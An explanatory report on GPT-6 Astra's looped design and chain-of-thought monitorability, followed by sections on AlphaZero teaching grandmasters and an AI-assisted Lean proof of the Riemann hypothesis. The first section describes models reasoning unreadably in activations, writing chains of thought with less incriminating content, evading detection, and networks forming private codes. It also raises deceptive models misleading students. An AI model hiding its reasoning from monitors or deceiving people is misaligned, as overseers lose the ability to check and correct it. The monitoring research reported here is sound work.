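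## GPT-6 Astra: reasoning that is not written down

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose design lets it do somewhat more computing before it writes each word. This is a small step towards latent reasoning, sometimes called neuralese, which takes place in a network's internal numbers and never appears as text. o3's chain of thought contained odd vocabulary, but people could still read it. News of Astra's design alarmed safety researchers, who rely on written reasoning to work out why a model did what it did.

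### How a looped network works

Almost all language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. To produce a token, an ordinary transformer converts the text so far into lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer changes in turn. The top layer's output gives the probabilities for the next token, and the model then starts again at the bottom layer to produce the token after that.

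A layer can use what lower layers worked out for earlier tokens, but nothing from the top of the stack gets back to the bottom except the token itself. This limits how much the model can do in sequence without writing. Suppose a task takes 600 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer can do one step. A transformer with 60 layers needs ten passes through the stack, so it has to write at least nine tokens along the way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a safety opportunity, because people can monitor a model that has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Researchers from several rival companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the paper.

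Recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, relaxes this limit. It works roughly as follows:

1. The first few layers turn the text into activations.
2. A block of layers in the middle of the stack changes the activations.
3. The block's output goes back in at the bottom of the same block, which applies the same operations again. This happens a set number of times.
4. The last few layers turn the result into probabilities, and the model writes one token.
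5. The whole process starts again with the longer text.

Suppose a looped model has 40 layers, with 10 before the block, 20 in it and 10 after it. If it runs the block three times, each token gets 80 layers' worth of computing, so the 600-step task takes eight passes and at least seven intermediate tokens. If the same 40-layer network runs the block 29 times, the task fits into a single pass and the model doesn't need to write anything before the answer.

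The loop can also carry much more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits. If the block's output for one position is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits.

Companies are also interested in looped transformers because they could reduce costs. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A model that did all its reasoning in loops would write only its final answer. The article gives the impression that looped models work this way, but Astra still writes a chain of thought. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as adding layers to an ordinary transformer does. A model that does more computation between tokens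 may need fewer of them, but making the model larger would have the same effect.

### The alarm, and OpenAI's reply

The technology publication The Information first reported the story shortly before Astra's release on 3 September. It said the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside and outside OpenAI worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

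Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the decision was "potentially reckless". He pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, which investigators had reconstructed partly by reading the agents' chains of thought.

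The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* collects many of the other reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in that investigation, said the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", although he inferred from the report that Astra's use of the technique was limited. He was most worried that OpenAI would extend it until the model reasoned almost entirely in its activations. Alex Mallen's scenario comes close to the full claim about lost communication. Mallen argued that models able to reason privately for any length of time might learn concepts people don't have, and that groups of agents might then exchange activations because that is more efficient than writing.

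Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" that started with confused reporting, and said that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", then wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, said that the day a leading laboratory trained a large model with unmonitorable recurrence would be among the darkest in the current era of AI, but that this had not happened yet.

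Astra is therefore less than twice as deep as GPT-4, a model from 2023, and is far from being able to reason at unlimited length without writing it down. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't check the comparison or use it to calculate a number of loops.

The statement also covers only current models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could now choose to increase the recurrence massively. In the invented model above, that would mean going from 3 repeats to 29. A model might gain little from repeats it hadn't been trained to use. If it did gain, changing a setting could make the amount of hidden reasoning jump between releases, without the model having to reach any particular level of intelligence. Kokotajlo worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and he urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard with precise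 technical specifications.

### Pachocki's three reasons

Pachocki had also said that written reasoning was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, explains those reasons.

According to the essay, OpenAI trusted written reasoning because the company rewards a model for its results but tries not to reward or punish anything in its chain of thought, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to tidy it up. Pachocki still calls the method critical, but says that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

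His first reason is that reasoning is no longer separate from communication. Agents now pause mid-task to message people, consult other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, and training that shapes the messages may also affect the reasoning around them.

The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about, and manipulating, their own reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that told models to follow a constraint while writing their chains of thought. Astra did so in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although its control weakened over longer stretches. The same ability could make a chain of thought less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. Its warnings about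 undetected misbehaviour are based largely on tests that told the model to avoid detection, and it reports that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall.

The third reason is that models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning. This doesn't require a new architecture, because better training can let a network do more in the same number of layers. Similarly, a child who has learned the multiplication tables can answer 7 × 8 at once, while a younger child has to count in sevens. Pachocki attributes the change to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

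The institute measured this ability with competition mathematics. It estimated how long the problems take people, then found the length of problem that each model got right half the time without writing any working. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis, puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The estimates are rough, but even 8 minutes is more than twice the institute's figure for Sol.

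How much of this comes from the looping is still in dispute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Korbak attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to "architecture changes". Part of his evidence is that, over several generations, OpenAI's models have become better both at controlling their written reasoning and at doing without it. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the drop is larger than the earlier trend predicted, and that nobody seems to have forecast it. A jump over time like this one does not reveal its cause. OpenAI could test the effect of the looping by training two smaller models on the same data, one with the loop and one without, and comparing what each can do without writing.

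If Korbak is right, the outlook is worse in one respect, because a company can decide to use fewer loops but no company wants to train a less intelligent model.

### Measuring how much can go unwritten

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is an informal version of a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it using circuits, which break a calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a smooth function to one number. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output, so operations that can happen in parallel don't add to it.

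A unit in a network might multiply each of four inputs by a weight, add up the results and replace any negative total with zero. All four multiplications can happen at once, so they add 1 to the depth. The sum adds 2, because the results are first added in pairs and then the two subtotals are added together. Replacing a negative total with zero adds 1 more. The unit performs eight operations, but its depth is 4.

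The same function can have many circuits, some of them needlessly roundabout, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*)

Here *f* is the function the network computes. The circuits must compute *f*, and their size can grow at most polynomially with the number of network parameters. This rules out a table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but far too large.

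The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens. For each readable point *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes *u* directly from other readable points. Then:

Opaque serial depth = max over readable points *u* of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is practically impossible, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. In these bounds, *T* is the length of the text in tokens.

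| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps, so ordinary growth in models doesn't add much room for hidden sequential reasoning.

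A change of design can add far more depth. In an ordinary transformer, depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and looping a block has the same effect as adding the repeated layers. Some experimental models feed their final activations back in as the next "thought" without choosing a token. If people can't read those thoughts, the depth is multiplied by the number of thoughts, so a 60-layer model that produces 10,000 in a row can apply 600,000 layers before it writes anything readable. If a model could also store activations in a permanent memory and keep working on them from one conversation to the next, its depth would have no fixed limit.

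### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times or 1.1 times

Google's DiffusionGemma shows that the result depends heavily on which points count as readable. The model starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens to which it gives a high probability.

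Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose design it adapts.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

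The middle figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large, or roughly ten times Gemma 4's.

To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues reduced each blend to a few tokens. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it evidently wasn't relying on the rest of the blend. They then looked at the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. With the probability cutoff, most were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret, probably because the model often gave its first choice a very high probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

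This is good evidence for the lower figure, and in separate tests monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. The evidence doesn't extend to every model with latent states, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes the blends towards real tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that another design, or a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make the blends much harder to read.

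### What depth leaves out

DiffusionGemma also shows that each step can be readable without the steps forming an argument a reader can follow. Any word on its canvas can change at any revision, and later words can influence earlier ones. A reader may therefore see what changed at each revision without knowing why, as with successive drafts of an essay. An ordinary chain of thought often gives reasons for its steps, but opaque serial depth doesn't measure this difference.

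Depth also doesn't measure how much a model gets done in each step. Two networks of the same shape have the same depth even if one is far better trained, so depth doesn't capture the third of Pachocki's reasons. A developer could truthfully report the same depth for two models even if the newer one no longer had to write out its reasoning on problems where the older one did.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether a model's output counts as readable, which developers can apply before training starts. The output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, if later training adds no new kinds of output, and if nobody modifies the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Feeding the model a sum of several tokens' numbers, for example, breaks the rule.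 A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, so "vantage illusions parted" would pass.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that is hard to dispute, and they recommend publishing it alongside direct tests of monitoring. By their rule, depth in models with downloadable weights has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. An industry standard of the kind Kokotajlo asked for could use this measure to limit looping, but would need something else for models that do more per layer.

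### Asking another model what the numbers mean

If a model's reasoning stays in its activations, people might still be able to translate it. The simplest tool, the logit lens, treats activations from the middle of a network as if they came from the final layer and reads off the most likely tokens. Engels and colleagues used it on DiffusionGemma. The logit lens produces a list of single words, so it is better at showing guesses at the next word than at showing a plan or a calculation.

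Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. An oracle starts as a copy of the model that researchers want to study. They insert activations from the original into the copy at placeholder tokens, ask a question and train the copy to give the right answer. The training used about a million examples of three kinds:

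- questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone someone had told the assistant to adopt;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive;
- predicting the words that came just before or after the activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models altered to conceal information. Twenty of these would help a user guess a secret word but never say it. An oracle given their activations named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also looked inside the model. In another test, the models followed a secret instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Researchers also trained models on facts about invented people, and oracles recovered some of them. The oracles received only the activations from a person's name and got about 14% of the facts right for models with downloadable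 weights and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These are real successes, because neither the secret words nor the facts appeared in the text the models were processing. But an oracle that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and its wrong answers sound the same as its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrongly because nothing in their training teaches them to say when they are unsure. An oracle can also get a correct answer by using the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text, in which case people could have learned the same thing by reading that text.

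In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained their oracle on better questions, which made its answers less vague and reduced false details, though it still made things up frequently. A simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. On the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold, so a supervisor would get no answer about the rest. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason in their activations, where there is no chain of thought to read.

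### Translating there and back

A natural language autoencoder takes a different approach, which doesn't need questions with known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, reads an activation and writes a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Both first learn from descriptions that another language model wrote. Training then reduces this error:

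error = 1 − cos(reconstruction, original)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect reconstruction has an error of zero. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain the information in that activation.

The description must contain the information, but its words may not have their usual meanings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. If the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the score would be just as good, but a person would misread every description that mentioned either animal. Two networks trained together, with no outside check on what their words mean, could develop a private code, much as the agents in the translation game came to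 use "punk" for "child".

Denamganaï tested two of these systems and found some sign of a private convention in one of them, but the convention didn't explain the systems' main weakness, which was false detail. He gave monitors a description and several accounts of the conversation it came from, only one of which was true. A gain of 0% meant the description helped no more than a randomly chosen one, and 100% meant a perfect ranking.

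When the false accounts were about other conversations, the monitors did well, gaining 58% to 74% on one of the two models. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details, a language model judging from the descriptions gained 12% on that model and about 25% on the other. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. An Activation Oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The descriptions conveyed the subject of a conversation but were a poor guide to what was said about it.

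In another test, closer to what supervisors would need, Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and compared the model's answers with and without them. This showed when a hint had caused the answer. A simple detector trained for this purpose alone could find the hint's influence in the activations, but the hint never appeared in the autoencoders' descriptions.

Current tools can therefore translate the gist of an activation but not reliably the details, which often matter most. The detector did find the missing information, which suggests that the problem is in the tools. That is more encouraging than Golem's untranslatable paradox. But people had to know what to look for before they could train the detector, so they couldn't train one for a concept they don't have.

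All of these experiments used models that write out their reasoning or are able to. A fair test on a looped model would start with problems whose intermediate results people know. If a model works out 17 × 24 + 9 without writing, a good translator should find the intermediate result, 408. Passing many such tests would give people some reason to trust the translator on problems where they can't check the middle steps, though less reason as the problems became more unfamiliar. Pachocki hopes to use monitors that read both the chain of thought and the activations.

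### A fluent model with missing steps

Astra converses fluently, so it is neither unable to communicate nor silent. People have had only minor trouble understanding its reasoning so far. The AI Security Institute found that Astra's chain of thought was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with unclear meanings, but that people could generally follow it. Some of the phrases would probably make sense to a reader with the right background. The institute also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks.

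The failure at issue is mismatch by omission. Astra's written reasoning can be clear and accurate but leave out steps that affected the answer. Similarly, an accountant who does most of a calculation in her head and writes down three lines may write nothing false, but an auditor still can't tell how she got the total. If asked to explain itself afterwards, Astra would produce another fluent text, and readers would be just as unsure what it left out.

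A model that reasoned entirely in its activations could be just as pleasant to talk to. Its users might not notice any difference, because most see at most summaries of the chain of thought. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, OpenAI's service failed to supply up to 80% of these summaries.

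## AlphaZero: teaching grandmasters what a superhuman program knows

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, knowing only the rules, so its ideas didn't come from human games. Unlike GPT-6 Astra, which writes fluently but may leave out steps, AlphaZero doesn't write at all. Researchers can therefore use it to test directly whether the best human players can learn ideas from a much stronger program that can't explain them.

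Much of what AlphaZero learned was familiar to human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, though none were present when training began. The Decoder reports that the network first learned the value of the pieces, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst. This burst was a jump during training, and it brought the program closer to human chess.

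Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65% accuracy. They call this a drift towards "alien representations". The drop could also mean that the network had already used those concepts and no longer needed to keep them. Either way, it doesn't show whether people could learn what the deeper layers contain.

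### Extracting an idea from a network

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method in full. It treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which in practice means a list of weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The method works roughly like this:

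1. Choose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These positions probably depend on something the program learned late in training.
2. For each position, take the line of play AlphaZero prefers and some lines that it considered but rated lower.
3. Find a list of weights, **v**, that gives the preferred line the higher score after every move: **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻. Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations in the preferred and inferior lines. The search favours lists in which most of the weights are zero. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.
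4. Find other positions where the same weights separate the preferred line from an inferior one. These are examples of the concept.
5. Train an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero on some of the examples and test it on the rest. Discard the concept if the copy doesn't learn it.
6. Discard the concept if the patterns in human games describe it as well as the patterns in AlphaZero's games do.

Suppose a network had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the inferior one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 pass because they give the preferred line a score of 5 and the inferior line a score of 3. Many other weights would pass too, but each extra move and each extra inferior line adds an inequality that rules some of them out.

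The test with the weaker copy eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games eliminated 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would remain after both.

The training test is good evidence that the surviving concepts are real and useful, because copies trained on a concept's examples improved much more than control copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The comparison with human games is less conclusive, since grandmasters may know an idea that rarely appears in their recorded games.

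### A bishop takes a detour

In one of the positions Schut and colleagues showed to a grandmaster, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

The pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king, although White seems to have wasted a move. A few moves later, Black moves a knight, uncovering a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen and then captures the bishop. By the usual count of piece values, White has given up 9 points for 6.

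According to AlphaZero's analysis, White is now better and can keep developing its pieces. If Black's pawn were not on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players already know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but here White provokes the weakness to prepare the sacrifice, and the reward comes slowly instead of in an immediate attack.

A second example of the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They could describe the concept only loosely, as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and they gave the grandmasters no description.

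### Four grandmasters, before and after

The four players were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. In the second, they studied the same positions along with the lines AlphaZero chose. In the third, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

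| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Every player improved, and the overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One said it was "not easy to understand what to do" in one position. On the concept with the bishop's detour, the player went from zero correct answers out of four to two out of four.

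Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 positions, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, which still suggests a real improvement but is much weaker evidence for one than the reported figures.

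The bigger problem is that the human study had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some copies of the network did. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the four players learned particular concepts or just to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard already look for strange moves. Some of the new positions may also have been easier, and the player with the lowest first score improved the most, which would tend to happen by chance alone.

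The study therefore suggests that a few examples can help the best players find more of AlphaZero's moves. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the method kept only concepts that were easy to teach to another network. The players also had limited time and couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with them. A spoken explanation might have helped too.

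### Move 37 and professional Go

The board game Go provides evidence from many more players. In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge. DeepMind's David Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some people thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

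*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers estimated a person would have played the move about once in 10,000 times. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Even DeepMind staff watching in London spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. But Silver says Go players now consider the move reasonable. They have also adopted corner patterns from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. During training, it rediscovered the patterns people had developed over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own.

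Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how professional play changed. They took more than 5.8 million moves from between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, and had a superhuman program called KataGo assess each one:

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

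If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the quality of the player's move is 97. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

Most moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, and novel moves by about 1.1 points. A novel move is the first move in a game that departs from every earlier game on record. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than others, so their larger improvement nearly closed the gap.

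The blogger TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same data show only a minimal effect on human play. But an improvement of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60. If two players were otherwise equal and only one had improved this much, by move 60 KataGo would give that player about a 68% chance of winning. The real advantage would be smaller, because KataGo's estimates assume much better play afterwards than people can manage.

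Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved as well. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. The study can't prove that AI caused the change, because it had no comparable group of professionals without access to AI. Players also train with programs like KataGo, so it would miss any mistakes they had copied from it. Still, such a sudden improvement after decades of little change is hard to explain any other way.

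Lee said in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between players because the best ones make better use of it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). Even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the opening game of a three-game match against KataGo that month, as 이 (2026) reports in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that a person won a series against a program, but this would show equal strength only if the program gave no head start.

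### Learning when success is harder to check

Go and chess suit this kind of teaching unusually well because their rules are fixed and their results are clear. Poker adds luck and hidden cards, but its players have also learned from a program. Dharna and colleagues describe how Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 to win only $100 or $200. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. After losing to Libratus, they began to use them, and the bets are now much more common in high-stakes games.

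People may understand a machine's idea and still not want to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayal, learned from the program Diplodocus to fight for easily defended areas when under attack, instead of protecting his home territory. But he won't copy its opening for Germany, which gambles on France not attacking. He suspects the opening would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

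Players of all these games still find out whether they won. Outside games, such feedback may matter a great deal. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. It compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw the AI's explanations but never found out the right answers, the pairs did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pairs did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

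Only ten of the 74 studies included feedback and none tested its effect directly, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The studies also measured how well people worked with an AI, not what they learned from it. But the pattern makes sense, because people who never see the right answer can't easily tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one.

### Language models as teachers

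Unlike AlphaZero, a language model could answer a student's questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models teach people through conversation. The model would keep track of what a person already knows, then teach ideas just beyond that. For example, a chess program that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but not slow manoeuvres, and set puzzles to match.

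Kim and colleagues also discuss adding new words to a model's vocabulary for concepts that have no human name. In one existing method, a new word stands for the model's own idea of a "good" answer. People could then ask the model about that idea and gradually learn how it might differ from theirs. This would help with the problem Schut and colleagues had in describing AlphaZero's concepts, provided the model used the word consistently.

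The proposal has no results from human students yet, and it depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its student, and they recommend examining a model's internal workings directly when safety is at stake. Current tools that translate activations into text could help, but they often get details wrong.

Knowledge that no human has would also be harder to find in a language model. Schut and colleagues could compare AlphaZero's games with people's because the program had never seen any human games. A language model learns from human writing, so an idea that seems new may come from an obscure, decades-old paper.

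Mathematics or programming would be a good place to start, because people can check the answers. Researchers could choose a type of problem that a model solves much better than experts do. The model would teach its method to one group, while another group studied ordinary worked examples for just as long. Both groups would then solve new problems without the model. If the first group did clearly better, its members would have learned something from the model that they could use on their own.

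## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that computers have checked and people do not yet understand

Grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's ideas by studying its good moves. In November 2026, mathematicians received a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their most famous open problem. The proof was harder to learn from because it was about 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain it.

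The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step.

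### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

Alpöge chose the general direction, which was to adapt a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting each zero as many times as it repeats. If such a polynomial has a tenfold zero at every point someone wants to count, there can be at most 100 points. But mathematicians recognise repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody can differentiate a whole number such as 12.

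Claude proposed imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, so a sum up to a trillion needs about a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the whole argument into three steps:

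1. The chains and a great deal of other number theory show that certain sums over primes stay below a ceiling throughout some very long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would make those sums break through the ceiling, so there are no zeros on the right.
3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so there are none on the left either.

Mathematicians already understood the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

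The proof came as a surprise. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s. Some of the suddenness may come from all-or-nothing scoring, since a famous problem counts as either solved or unsolved. There had also been intermediate results. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August but found a related theorem while trying.

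### What the computers checked

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

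The day after the announcement, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified that the proof passed on all four. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they knew. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib, and several separately written programs checked the steps. Two of those programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

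The comparison with Mathlib rules out a proof that works only by changing a definition. If the code had redefined "zero" so that no number counted as one, every zero would lie on the line, but this would imply nothing about primes. People had written Mathlib's statement before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so it was safe from this kind of change.

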